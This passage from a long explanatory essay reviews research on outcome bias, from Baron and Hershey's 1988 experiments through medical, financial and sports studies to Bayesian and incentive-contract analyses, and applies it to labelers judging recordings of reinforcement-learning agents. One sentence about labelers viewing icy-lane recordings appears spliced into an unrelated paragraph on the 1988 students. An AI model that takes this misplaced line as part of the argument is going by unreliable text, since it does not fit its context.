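Participants who changed their minds mostly favoured the winner, even when the loser had chosen better. This is the most striking result of the five experiments, because the participants had a good reason to rate the loser higher and were taking a course on this subject. However, most participants did not change their minds, and all but 23 called the other student an average decision maker. Among those 23, winners received 6 ratings above average and 4 below, while losers received 2 above and 11 below.

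Hardly anyone gave the outcome as a reason. Many participants said everything was luck, and many criticised the choice of a deck whose contents nobody knew, especially after a loss. Only one person who showed the bias mentioned the result: "She still beat the odds". The participants don't seem to have noticed that the outcome was affecting them.

### A larger replication

These experiments were all small and drew on students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of Experiment 1 with 692 adults recruited online. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Each participant read one version of the heart surgery story, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed.

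When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, on the original scale from −3 to 3. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call large.

The gaps were also larger than in 1988, when the same two stories produced differences of 0.90 and 0.25 points. Aiyer and colleagues point out in *Reply to 2nd R&R decision letter review*, a response to their journal's editor, that with only 20 students, the 0.25 difference was not statistically significant on its own. They also advise against comparing the standardised effects from the two studies, because the designs differ. The students in 1988 rated both outcomes, so they could repeat their earlier answers and notice that only the outcome differed. A labeler who sees the two recordings on the ice side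 by side could notice this too.

Another possible reason for the larger effect is that participants had to answer four questions about the story correctly before rating the decision, including one about whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the outcome or suggested that it should matter. In other replications, the same group removed such questions or varied their position and found no difference, but they did not vary the questions' position here.

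The result for the physician is harder to interpret than the one for the patient because some participants objected that a physician shouldn't be making this decision at all. Ethical concerns, mostly this one, appeared in 45 of the 352 written explanations from people who read about the physician, but in only 3 of the 353 from people who read about the patient. They were also more common when the physician's operation had failed. The patient's version therefore gives a cleaner estimate of outcome bias, and the effect there was still substantial.

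### Should outcomes count?

In 1988, Baron and Hershey asked students whether outcomes should affect ratings of a decision, and most said no. In Experiment 1, they asked the last eight students, of whom seven said no and one was unsure. In Experiment 4, 29 of 33 said no. Four students in Experiment 1 said that they had ignored the outcomes, but they rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher than failures.

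The online participants in 2023 held the opposite view. Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether the outcome should be taken into account, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average answer was between 4.1 and 4.5 in every version of the story. Only 44 of the 705 participants (a count that includes a few left out of the main analysis) answered 1 or 2. The article's discussion section mistakenly describes these 44 as thinking outcomes were important.

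Those 44 people showed the bias too. Their average rating was 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Because the group was so small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. This agrees with the 1988 finding that people can be influenced by outcomes while believing they should not be, but it is weak evidence compared with the main result.

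The disagreement between the two samples may come partly from how the researchers asked. Participants in 2023 answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. The students in 1988 also answered afterwards, but those in Experiment 4 had to explain themselves in writing, which may have made them think harder. Their instructions had also ruled out private information, whereas the 2023 story did not say that the physician knew nothing beyond the death rate. A participant who assumed that he knew more would have had a reason to count the outcome.

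If the disagreement is real, it changes what the experiments show about the people in them. The students in 1988 made an error by their own standards, since they broke a rule they accepted. Most participants in 2023 followed the rule they endorsed, so anyone who calls their ratings biased has to argue that the rule itself is wrong. That argument is strong when the raters know all the odds, but researchers can't assume that ordinary raters already accept it.

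### Good news or bad news

A gap between ratings after success and ratings after failure could mean that success makes a decision look better than it was, that failure makes it look worse, or both. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues could tell which, because none of their participants rated the same decision without being told an outcome.

Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019), in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, added this missing condition. They asked 46 parents of young children to rate other parents' decisions to go against an authority figure's advice, on a scale from 1 (worst possible decision) to 7 (best). Each participant rated four decisions with a good outcome, a bad outcome and no outcome, in two sessions a week apart.

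| Subject of the decision | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational sport | 2.85 | 3.61 | 5.20 |
| Starting school | 3.22 | 4.37 | 5.00 |
| Car sickness | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.83 |
| Vaccination | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.44 | 4.19 |

On average, bad outcomes lowered the ratings by about as much as good outcomes raised them. But bad outcomes had the larger effect for the decisions about car sickness and school, and good outcomes had the larger effect for the decision about sport. The parents disapproved so strongly of refusing a vaccination that a bad outcome could hardly lower the rating any further.

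With only 46 participants and one story per subject, this study can't establish when good or bad outcomes matter more. It does show that the size of the gap can be misleading. The gap was smallest for vaccination, but that may be more because ratings had reached the end of the scale than because participants resisted the bias.

The replication has a similar weakness, since Aiyer and colleagues tested only one of the original stories and none of the gambles. *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) provides some separate support for the gamble results. In that study, 181 doctors and medical students rated a friend who bets on a coin flip instead of taking a certain $10. Over three pairs of bets, 86 people rated the winning bets higher in total, 9 rated the losing bets higher, and 86 showed no difference. In one pair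 the prize was accidentally $40 in the winning version and $35 in the losing one, but Liaw and colleagues report that this had little effect on the results.

### Why outcomes affect ratings

The salience of arguments probably explains some of the bias. Fischhoff's students also changed their minds about which facts were relevant after reading how a war had ended, so outcomes seem to affect what people pay attention to in more than one kind of judgment. But the evidence from the gambles is as mixed as the evidence from surgery. Whether the decision maker had won or lost affected which arguments students considered important. The foregone outcome had no significant effect on this, even though it affected their ratings.

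Some people may also think of luck as a personal trait. Baron and Hershey cite a 1975 study in which people were less willing to sell lottery tickets when they had picked the numbers themselves, as though their own picks were more likely to win. One student thought that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Anyone who believes this would expect a lucky physician to do well again, and would rather let a lucky classmate choose the next deck. This explanation fits the results of Experiments 4 and 5, but Baron and Hershey did not test it directly.

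Aiyer and colleagues examined whether perceived norms, meaning beliefs about what most people would do, could help explain the effect. Participants who read about a success agreed more strongly that most people would have chosen the operation (an average of 4.04 out of 5) than those who read about a failure (3.78). In an unplanned analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings. Beliefs about the decision maker's responsibility and about whether outcomes should count accounted for almost none of it.

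Even the 15% may be too high. As with the ratings of Ms. Russel, the influence could run the other way, because participants rated the decision before they said what most people would do.

Baron and Hershey expected the bias mainly because they thought people overextend a useful rule of thumb, which is to judge a decision by its result. The rule is useful outside experiments because people seldom know everything the decision maker knew, and bad results often do come from bad decisions. Someone who relies on it every day may keep using it when it no longer applies. One student came close to stating the rule: "the outcome is an indication of how well the decision was made".

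This explanation fits the online participants particularly well, since most of them said that outcomes should count. It fits foregone outcomes less well. A person who takes a certain $200 gets $200 wherever the wheel stops, so raters who assume that good results come from good decisions would rate him the same each time. Their rule would have to be something like "a good decision beats the alternative", which is closer to the comparison in regret theory. None of these studies tested the explanation by first giving raters practice in a setting where results were unrelated to decision quality. If the bias is an overextended habit, that practice should weaken it.

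## Outcome bias among professionals and where money is at stake

The students who rated the bypass operation had no medical training and nothing to gain from a careful answer. But most people who judge such decisions for a living, or who spend their own money on the judgment, are also influenced by the outcome. Unlike the questionnaires, though, studies of working professionals often can't rule out that the outcome gave the professionals useful information about the decision's quality.

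### Doctors judging other doctors

In 1985, anaesthetists in the United States began a long study of malpractice claims in their specialty. Because the study relied on independent reviewers to judge whether substandard care had contributed to each injury, the investigators also checked the reviewers for bias, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the patient-safety foundation APSF. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases that had ended in either temporary or permanent injury and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate.

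The anaesthetists were less likely to approve of the same care when the injury was permanent. They all knew the specialty, so ignorance of medicine can't explain the result. But a summary of a real case leaves things out, and a reviewer might have taken permanent damage as a sign that the anaesthetist had been slow to notice a problem. Every patient in these cases was harmed, so the experiment compared bad outcomes with worse ones and included no good ones.

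A more recent experiment included good outcomes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands each read six cases in which a trainee had diagnosed a patient with ambiguous symptoms. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which said how the patient fared. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

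The supervisors rated the trainees' reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, giving an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Scores from 1 to 5 meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome brought the average score close to a fail. The supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad outcome (2.35 per case, against 1.80). Most of their feedback was about the trainee's process, not the result. Baron and Hershey's students had likewise criticised the choice of the mystery deck, not the loss.

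One survey of American physicians, however, found little outcome bias. It described malpractice cases in which a primary care doctor had not referred a patient to a specialist, and asked whether the patient should have been referred. Varying the patient's symptoms changed the answers substantially, but varying what later happened to the patient changed them very little. This may be because the physicians were judging what should be done for a patient, a familiar clinical problem, rather than grading a colleague.

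### Paying an adviser for a lucky draw

People might judge more carefully if they stood to lose something from a biased judgment. Aiyer and colleagues mention experiments in which investment outcomes affected people's trust in financial agents, even though chance alone determined those outcomes.

In the first of these experiments, in Tilburg, the Netherlands, each of 67 students owned 100 points, and another student, the adviser, decided how many to put into a risky asset. Each point risked earned a profit of 2.5 points with probability 1/3 and was lost with probability 2/3, so the average gain was about 17%. The owner saw how much the adviser had risked and could then give the adviser a reward of up to 100 points from a separate fund. The same pairs played five rounds, which gave owners a reason to reward the level of risk they wanted in the next round.

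About half of the owners chose the reward before learning whether the investment had succeeded, and they paid roughly 19 points on average in either case. Owners who already knew the result paid 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure.

These owners knew the odds and the amount at risk, so they could not have learned anything about the adviser from the draw. But rewards are an imperfect measure of how owners rated their advisers, because an owner who has just made a large profit may simply want to share it. Such generosity could explain part of the gap but not all of it, since owners whose advisers had risked only a little still had most of their points after a failure, and they paid no more than owners who had lost nearly everything.

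Two further experiments removed the shared money. In one, 297 people recruited online imagined that an adviser had invested $10,000 for them, and separately rated their satisfaction with the decision and with its outcome. They were still more satisfied with the decision after a success. In the other experiment, held in Heidelberg, clients told an adviser which of five strategies they wanted, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and later sent a message saying how satisfied they were with the adviser's decision. Clients whose adviser had gone against their request and been lucky were more satisfied than clients whose adviser had followed it and been unlucky.

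That last result is striking because the clients had said in advance what they wanted. However, all of these people were reporting satisfaction, and a client can be glad that an adviser disobeyed but still think it was a bad decision.

### Punishing a worker for an unlucky die

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, designed a game that deals with several of these objections. One student, the principal, had $7 and would win another $6 if a die showed a winning number. The principal started with one winning number. A second student, the worker, had $13 and could buy the principal up to four more for 50 cents each. The principal always learned how many the worker had bought, and could then punish the worker by taking away up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken.

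In Brownback and Kuhn's game, buying more numbers made a win more likely, but the principal could already see the agent's effort, so winning gave no further evidence of it. Some principals knew the result of the roll when they chose the punishment, and others did not.

They also recruited people online who had no stake in the roll. Some of these third parties paid from their own money to punish workers. Others saw a single round and guessed how many numbers the worker had bought per round, on average, over the game's 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the true average earned an extra $1.

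| Who judged | What they chose | Effect of a winning roll | Effect of each extra number bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 principals who knew the roll | Punishment | −$0.67 | −$0.36 |
| 99 third parties | Punishment | −$0.28 | −$0.20 |
| 100 third parties | Guess of the worker's average | +0.16 numbers | +0.46 numbers |

A lucky roll affected the principals' decisions nearly as much as two extra numbers did. Anger at losing might explain this, and so might a wish to even things out, since a principal who lost ended up poorer than the worker. These explanations fit the third parties less well, because they neither won nor lost on the roll and were poorer than the worker in every case. Yet a winning roll reduced their punishments as much as a 1.4 standard deviation increase in effort did, the same figure as for the principals.

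The guesses are closest to a pure test of judgment, because nobody was being rewarded or punished and people could earn more only by being right. People still thought that a worker whose principal had won was more generous in general. This effect was small compared with the effect on punishment, and about a third as large as the effect of one purchased number. Brownback and Kuhn had no unpaid group making the same guesses, so their experiment shows that the bias can persist when people are paid for accuracy, but not whether payment reduces it.

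Principals who did not know the roll based their punishments more on effort. They reduced punishment by $0.57 for each extra number a worker bought, compared with $0.36 for principals who knew the roll, although a difference of this size could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.08). This matters because punishment affected how many numbers workers bought in the next round. Each dollar of punishment led workers who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more, but led those who had bought all four to buy 0.19 fewer.

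Few principals tried to protect themselves from outcome bias. When Brownback and Kuhn let them choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment, almost 90% looked if it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. The workers better understood that seeing the roll would affect the punishment. When they controlled whether the principal saw it, they revealed 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones, and 64% were willing to pay to reveal a win.

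Repetition did not weaken the bias either. In the rounds where workers controlled the information, a revealed win reduced punishments as much late in the session as early on. But nobody told the principals when a punishment had been undeserved, so this is weak evidence about what practice with feedback would do.

### Rewarding the worse choice

If a principal pays an agent for good results, the agent may earn more by choosing the worse option. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) registered a plan to test this. An agent chooses between two lotteries, one of which is better for anyone who prefers more money, because it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. A principal then sees the choice and the results of both lotteries, and decides whether to pay the agent a bonus.

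The worse lottery could win the bonus. For example, suppose lottery A pays the number rolled on a die, in dollars. Lottery B pays 90 cents more than A on a roll of 1 to 5, but only 90 cents in total on a 6.

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Lottery B | $1.90 | $2.90 | $3.90 | $4.90 | $5.90 | $0.90 |

B's six possible prizes are the same as A's with 10 cents taken off each, so A is the better choice. But B pays more than A on five rolls out of six, so a principal who gives the bonus whenever the chosen lottery paid more than the other would teach people to choose B. This is the foregone-outcome effect from Baron and Hershey's gambles, except that here the person being judged can respond to it. Loewenfeld's experiment is designed to test whether real principals are biased enough to make the worse choice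 profitable.

### Narrow wins and losses in sport

Laboratory games let researchers control the information, but they use students and small sums. In professional sport, the people judging decisions are experienced and have a great deal at stake, and many results could easily have gone the other way.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, studies outcome bias in basketball. Losing by 20 points is good evidence that something is wrong with a team. Losing by one point instead of winning by one is hardly evidence, since a single shot decides it. If coaches respond only to what they learn about their team from a game, they should be about equally likely to change the starting line-up after a one-point loss as after a one-point win.

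In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price describes data from more than 20,000 NBA games in which coaches were 17% more likely to change their starters after a close loss than after a close win. The probability of a change fell abruptly between losing by one point and winning by one. Teams that narrowly lost and teams that narrowly won had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so the result did not reflect a difference in quality.

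The three economists also looked at luck more directly, using the opposing team's free throws. These are unobstructed shots awarded after a foul, and a coach has little influence over whether an opponent makes them. On 24 February 2010, for instance, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws and the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. At the league's usual rate of 75%, the Pistons would have scored 16.5 points and the Clippers 18. Chance at the free-throw line left the Pistons about 10 points worse off in a game they lost by six.

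When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters in the next game. The effect is small, but a rational coach would not respond to this luck at all. Price argues that the difference does not come from clever coaches having their players foul the worst shooters, because opponents' success rates would then be consistent over time for the best coaches, and they are not. Betting markets also did not anticipate how well opponents would shoot their free throws.

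This comes about as close as field data can to ruling out an informative outcome, but it doesn't establish that the coaches misjudged their own decisions. A coach can be fired after a few defeats, as Earl Watson of the Phoenix Suns was in 2017 after three games, and may want to be seen doing something after a loss. In that case, the owners might be the ones with the bias. The changes do seem to be mistakes for the team, since BYU News reports an estimate that overreaction leads to about one extra loss per team each season.

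Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, repeated the basketball analysis and got the same result. They also found the pattern in the top women's league, college basketball and the National Football League, although in some cases it had weakened over time. Lefgren, Platt and Price had first studied American football, in a 2011 version of their paper.

Important association football matches that end in a tie may go to a shootout, in which the teams take turns at penalty kicks. Kausel, Ventura and Rodriguez (2019), in *Outcome bias in subjective ratings of performance*, collected the ratings that reporters for the website Goal gave to 1,157 players in 43 such matches. Players received higher ratings when their team won the shootout. The same pattern appeared when comparing the same player across matches, so the difference does not arise merely because better players win more shootouts.

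A reporter might reasonably give credit for a well-taken penalty, so Kausel and colleagues excluded everyone who had taken part in the shootout. The difference in ratings persisted among the other players, who had finished playing before the first kick. The shootout result could still be informative about how they played if the better-playing team tended to win, but Kausel and colleagues cite research suggesting that it doesn't. The reporters were rating whole performances, which include skill and effort as well as decisions, so this is outcome bias in a somewhat wider sense than Baron and Hershey's.

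In *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. After narrow losses, coaches marked players down sharply and player turnover tripled. The bad outcome affected ratings more than the good one, whereas in the online experiment with the $10,000 investment, the good outcome had the larger effect. No general rule has emerged about which matters more.

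Outside sport, it is much harder to find results that reveal nothing about the quality of a decision. Brownback and Kuhn cite research in which company boards punished chief executives for market shocks, and voters punished politicians for economic conditions beyond their control. But neither boards nor voters see most of the decisions they are judging, and a company's performance in a bad market may be some evidence of how well its chief executive prepared for one.

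### When the effect is weaker

More senior and experienced professionals seem to show less outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias in medicine, and that making people's professional identity salient strengthens it. In a working paper on managers' evaluations of workers, Yashiki (2025) reports that bias declined with experience. It is hard to tell why seniority and experience might help. Senior people may have learned to discount luck, or organisations may promote those who already did.

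Ferguson found more outcome bias when coaches' evaluations drew on less complete performance measures. People may rely more on the result when they have little other evidence, and some of that reliance may be reasonable. *Don't confuse luck with skill when rewarding performance*, a UTS article about a football study, argues that if luck influences judgments in football, where there are huge amounts of data, it probably does so even more in ordinary workplaces. Ferguson's finding supports that argument.

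Findings vary more in experiments where one person can repay another for good or bad treatment. Brownback and Kuhn describe one from 2003 in which only intentions mattered. In another, from 1995, outcomes mattered less when participants could compare a person's intentions with those of others. In a third, the effect of outcomes shrank as rewarding or punishing became more expensive. These experiments don't overturn the general pattern, but they suggest that its size depends on the task.

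Loyalty may also matter. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which outcomes improved people's views of their own group, but had no effect when the outcomes reflected badly on it.

### What carries over to paid labelers

Like Brownback and Kuhn's third parties, a labeler comparing recordings of an artificial agent judges a stranger's actions and has no stake in the outcome. That lack of a stake is therefore not a good reason to assume that labelers ignore luck.

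Hiring experts may help a little, but the anaesthetists and the supervisors of trainee doctors were experts and still showed outcome bias. Paying for accuracy is difficult because an engineer who collects preferences usually has no correct answer to check them against. Brownback and Kuhn could check each guess against what the worker had actually done. Paying labelers to agree with one another would not solve this, because a labeler who expected the others to favour recordings with lucky outcomes would earn more by favouring them too.

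The sizes of these effects do not apply directly to labelers, because the doctors, principals and reporters mostly scored one case at a time, while a labeler sees two recordings together and picks one. Comparing cases directly may make luck easier to recognise, as it seems to have done with Kneer and Machery's two mothers. But this helps most when both recordings show the same action in the same situation, which two segments of an agent's ordinary behaviour seldom do.

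## When an outcome is good evidence about a decision

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments so that the outcome would give raters no information about the quality of the decision. Outside a laboratory, outcomes often provide such information, and a rater who ignores them loses it. So before calling a judgment biased, a critic has to show that the outcome gave the rater no useful evidence about the decision.

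The argument for ignoring outcomes has four steps:

1. The quality of a decision depends only on the options, probabilities and values available when someone made it.
2. The rater knows all of these.
3. The outcome therefore tells the rater nothing more about the decision's quality.
4. The outcome should therefore not change the rating.

The claim about quality is close to a definition. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) applies it in comparing three methods that turn observations from a lymph-node biopsy into probabilities of various diseases. The paper's standards for scoring the methods are designed to identify good decisions, so they exclude actual outcomes.

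What counts as "available" information is less clear. A physician who never opened the patient's file made a worse decision than one who read it, even if each chose sensibly given what they knew. A patient's death may prompt a rater to notice the unread file. But Baron and Hershey point out that someone who should have gathered more information or considered other options should have done so even if things turned out well.

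The claim that fails most often is that the rater knows everything relevant. Even when it holds, the outcome may help a rater who can't work out what the information implies. For example, a labeler could know every slip probability on a large *Frozen Lake* map and still be unable to calculate which of two routes is safer. Watching agents try both routes would help. This doesn't excuse the people who rated the bypass operation, because they read a single number for the risk of death. They only had to weigh that risk against the benefits, and an outcome doesn't show how much the decision maker valued each result.

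### How far a rating should move

Suppose that half of all decisions of some kind are good. Good ones succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 40%. Out of 200 decisions, the expected numbers are:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Bad decisions | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All decisions | 110 | 90 | 200 |

A rater who knows only that a decision succeeded should put the probability that it was good at 70/110, or about 64%. After a failure, the probability is 30/90, or about 33%. The outcome is evidence about the decision, so a rater who stayed at 50% in both cases would be making a mistake.

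Now suppose the rater already knows that the decision was good. The decision then belongs in the top row of the table, and learning that it failed only moves it to another column in that row, so the rating should not change.

Most raters have some but not all of the relevant information, and Bayes' rule applies to them too. If good decisions succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 40%, a success multiplies the odds that the decision was good by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and a failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

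| Probability that the decision was good, before the outcome | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 90% | 94% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rater who has studied the case and is 90% sure that the decision was good should still be 82% sure after it fails. This rater's confidence should be 12 points higher after a success than after a failure, compared with 30 points for a rater who began at 50%.

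Repeated outcomes are much stronger evidence than a single one. If someone makes five such decisions, either all good or all bad, and every one fails, the probability that the decisions were good falls from 50% to 3%.

The calculation also shows that reacting more strongly to bad outcomes than to good ones isn't necessarily a bias. A failure should lower a 50% probability by 17 points, while a success should raise it by only 14, because failures are less common than successes in this example.

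### Hidden information and unreliable accounts

People who defend judging decisions by their outcomes usually have in mind a rater who knows much less than the decision maker. Baron and Hershey accept the defence in such cases. Someone who knows only that a decision ended in a space-shuttle accident can reasonably start from the hypothesis that the decision was bad. Governments similarly set up inquiries after disasters but seldom after policies that turn out well.

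The case for using outcomes as evidence is stronger when decision makers have a reason to mislead the people judging them. A manager whose investment failed may be the only person who knows how good the prospects looked, and can exaggerate them more easily than explain away the loss.

But results can also be faked. Holmström's Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how branch managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts looked like successful sales but generated almost no profit.

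Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome. According to Lipshitz's (1995) reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on the practice for failing to establish that it was a bias. In 1988, they had made the same complaint about earlier studies.

Lipshitz objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened too. Bad decisions often lead to bad outcomes, but it doesn't follow that a bad outcome probably came from a bad decision. In the table above, a decision that was 90% likely to be good is still probably good after a failure. But Bayes' rule avoids this fallacy because it accounts for how common good decisions are and how often good and bad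 decisions fail. A failure lowers the probability that the decision was good whenever bad decisions fail more often than good ones.

Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That seems right, because a psychologist can measure how strongly outcomes affect ratings, and find out why, without knowing how strong the effect ought to be. To call the effect a bias, though, the psychologist needs a correct answer to compare the ratings with.

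### Learning about unknown odds

People also learn from outcomes about risks that nobody knew beforehand, as they might from an accident on Sally's road. This helps them make their next choice, as it did for the student who drew a losing card from the mystery deck and sensibly switched.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) analyses a longer series of choices. In each period, a walker takes either a short path that may have a snake on it or a long, safe detour. The walker doesn't know how common snakes are, and can find out whether there is one only by taking the short path. A walker who makes the best use of this information may try the short path for a while and then switch to the detour, but will switch only after meeting a snake, because an uneventful walk makes the path look safer. After switching, the walker learns nothing more about the path and never goes back.

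According to the analysis, the walker's policy is the best one available, even though the walker ends up overestimating the danger. An observer might think the walker overreacted to one bad experience. The walks before the snake appeared were also good decisions, because they were reasonable given what the walker knew at the time and provided useful information.

### Paying for results

Incentives give a different kind of reason to respond to outcomes. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied a principal who hires an agent but can't see how hard the agent works, only a payoff that depends on both effort and luck. A wage that depends on the payoff gives the agent a reason to make an effort, which a fixed wage doesn't, but it also exposes the agent to risk.

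For example, suppose hard work succeeds 70% of the time and slacking 40%. A worker gets satisfaction from a wage equal to twice the square root of its dollar amount, and working hard lowers satisfaction by 3 units. The worker will take the job only if it offers at least 17 units on average. An employer who can watch the work can offer $100 on condition that the worker works hard, which gives the worker 2 × √100 − 3 = 17 units.

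If the employer can't watch, the worker would do better to take the $100 and slack, for 20 units. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays $132.25 after a success and $42.25 after a failure. These wages give 23 and 13 units of satisfaction, so the worker can expect

Working hard: 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 13 − 3 = 17

Slacking: 0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 13 = 17

and a few cents more for success would tip the balance toward hard work. The contract costs the employer $105.25 on average. The extra $5.25 compensates the worker for the risk.

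Because the contract works, the employer knows before the result arrives that the worker has worked hard. A failure can only be bad luck, yet the worker still receives $90 less. Holmström calls this "quite surprising" in his lecture. The best contract looks as if the employer were inferring the worker's effort from the result, although "there is nothing to infer". Incentives can therefore justify rewarding lucky people without justifying a higher rating of their decisions.

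Holmström's main result concerns when further information should affect pay. According to the informativeness principle, part of which Steven Shavell proved independently, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the payoff doesn't already provide. Write x for the payoff, y for the additional signal and e for the agent's effort. The signal is worthless if

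f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x),

where f is the probability of seeing both x and y given the effort, g is the probability of x given the effort, and h is the probability of y given x. Effort does not appear in h, so to someone who knows the payoff, the signal reveals nothing more about effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists believe this to be the most robust result in the study of such contracts.

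In home insurance, for example, suppose good locks make a burglary less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence that the owner was careless, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The best policy charges the owner a fixed amount for any burglary and covers the rest. By the same reasoning, if care affected only the chance of a crash, the need to encourage care would not justify fining careless drivers more for greater damage.

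The principle supports using outcomes more often than one might expect. Even a very noisy signal has some value if using it costs nothing, so an employer can't dismiss a result just because luck played a large part in it. But if the employer can see the worker's effort, the result adds no information, and the $100 wage is better. Observing the action in Holmström's model has the same effect as knowing everything about the decision in the Bayesian example.

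A better result isn't always evidence of a better decision. Suppose a salesperson who works hard sells 12 machines in a good year and 7 in a bad one, while one who slacks sells 10 and 5. An employer who doesn't know what kind of year it was should conclude that someone who sold 10 slacked and someone who sold 7 worked hard. Holmström shows that the best contract can pay more for a lower result in cases like this, although he considers such contracts unrealistic.

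### Overweighting outcomes anyway

None of these defences applies to the gambles in Baron and Hershey's third experiment. The students knew the odds and were not setting anyone's pay, but they still rated winners' decisions higher.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated the bypass case and found an average rating of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure, on the scale from −3 to 3. In a later wave, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. How much of this gap is bias depends on the odds participants were given, and the questionnaire lists two death rates for the operation, 8% and 2%. If the higher rate went with success, as the order of the wording suggests, participants preferred the riskier operation because it had worked, and the figures understate the bias. If the higher rate went with failure, part of the gap is a reasonable response to the greater risk.

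When outcomes do carry information, people sometimes give them too little weight. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, studied how people judge auditors, who check companies' accounts. A bad outcome is evidence of negligence, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should have changed each participant's opinion, given that participant's earlier beliefs. Participants judged auditors too harshly when the calculated probability of negligence was relatively low, and too leniently when it was relatively high.

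This fits prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk in which people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. Grenier, Peecher and Piercey (2007), in *Judging Auditor Negligence*, put the crossover between the two at about 40%. If it were the same in the Bayesian example, raters who had been 90% confident in a decision that failed would overestimate the 18% chance that it was bad, while raters who had been only 50% confident would underestimate the 67% chance.

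Grenier and colleagues also found that most methods for making people rely less on outcomes reduced the excessive harshness but made the leniency worse. So people don't always give outcomes too much weight. The claim that they do is well supported where the outcome deserves no weight, but in other cases someone has to calculate how much it deserves. In *The outcome effect*, a review of this research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) similarly call for ways to help evaluators use the relevant information in outcomes without using it inappropriately.

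### What a labeler would have to know

A labeler who watches a video of the icy lane may not be able to see which way the agent tried to move. Suppose the labeler knows the slip probabilities and thinks that an agent on the middle square was equally likely to steer at the goal or at a hole. An agent that steers at the goal ends in a hole 1/4 of the time, and one that steers at a hole ends in one 3/4 of the time. If the agent ends in a hole, the probability that it was steering at the goal is therefore

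0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%.

If the recording ends at the goal, the probability is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.125), or about 86%. This labeler has a good reason to prefer the recording that ends at the goal, even when asked only about the agent's choice. An arrow on the screen showing the intended direction would remove that reason.

Other labelers can see the action but don't know the odds. A danger that nobody could have foreseen doesn't count against a person's decision. But action values in reinforcement learning depend on the task's real probabilities, whether or not the agent has learned them, and an engineer wants to know which actions are best under those probabilities. So what a labeler learns about the odds from a final state is relevant to the rating.

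Suppose a labeler thinks a patch of ice is equally likely to be firm, in which case agents cross safely 90% of the time, or treacherous, in which case they cross safely 30% of the time. The labeler's estimated chance of a safe crossing is 60%. If the labeler then watches one agent fall, the estimate drops to about 38%. A detour that works half the time now looks better than the ice instead of worse, so the labeler can reasonably change their preference.

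This justification does not apply when both recordings show the same step on the same ice. If one agent crosses and the other falls, both results give an estimated 48% chance of crossing, which applies to each recording. Even a labeler who knew nothing about the ice beforehand should call the two choices equally good, provided they can see that the actions and situations are the same.

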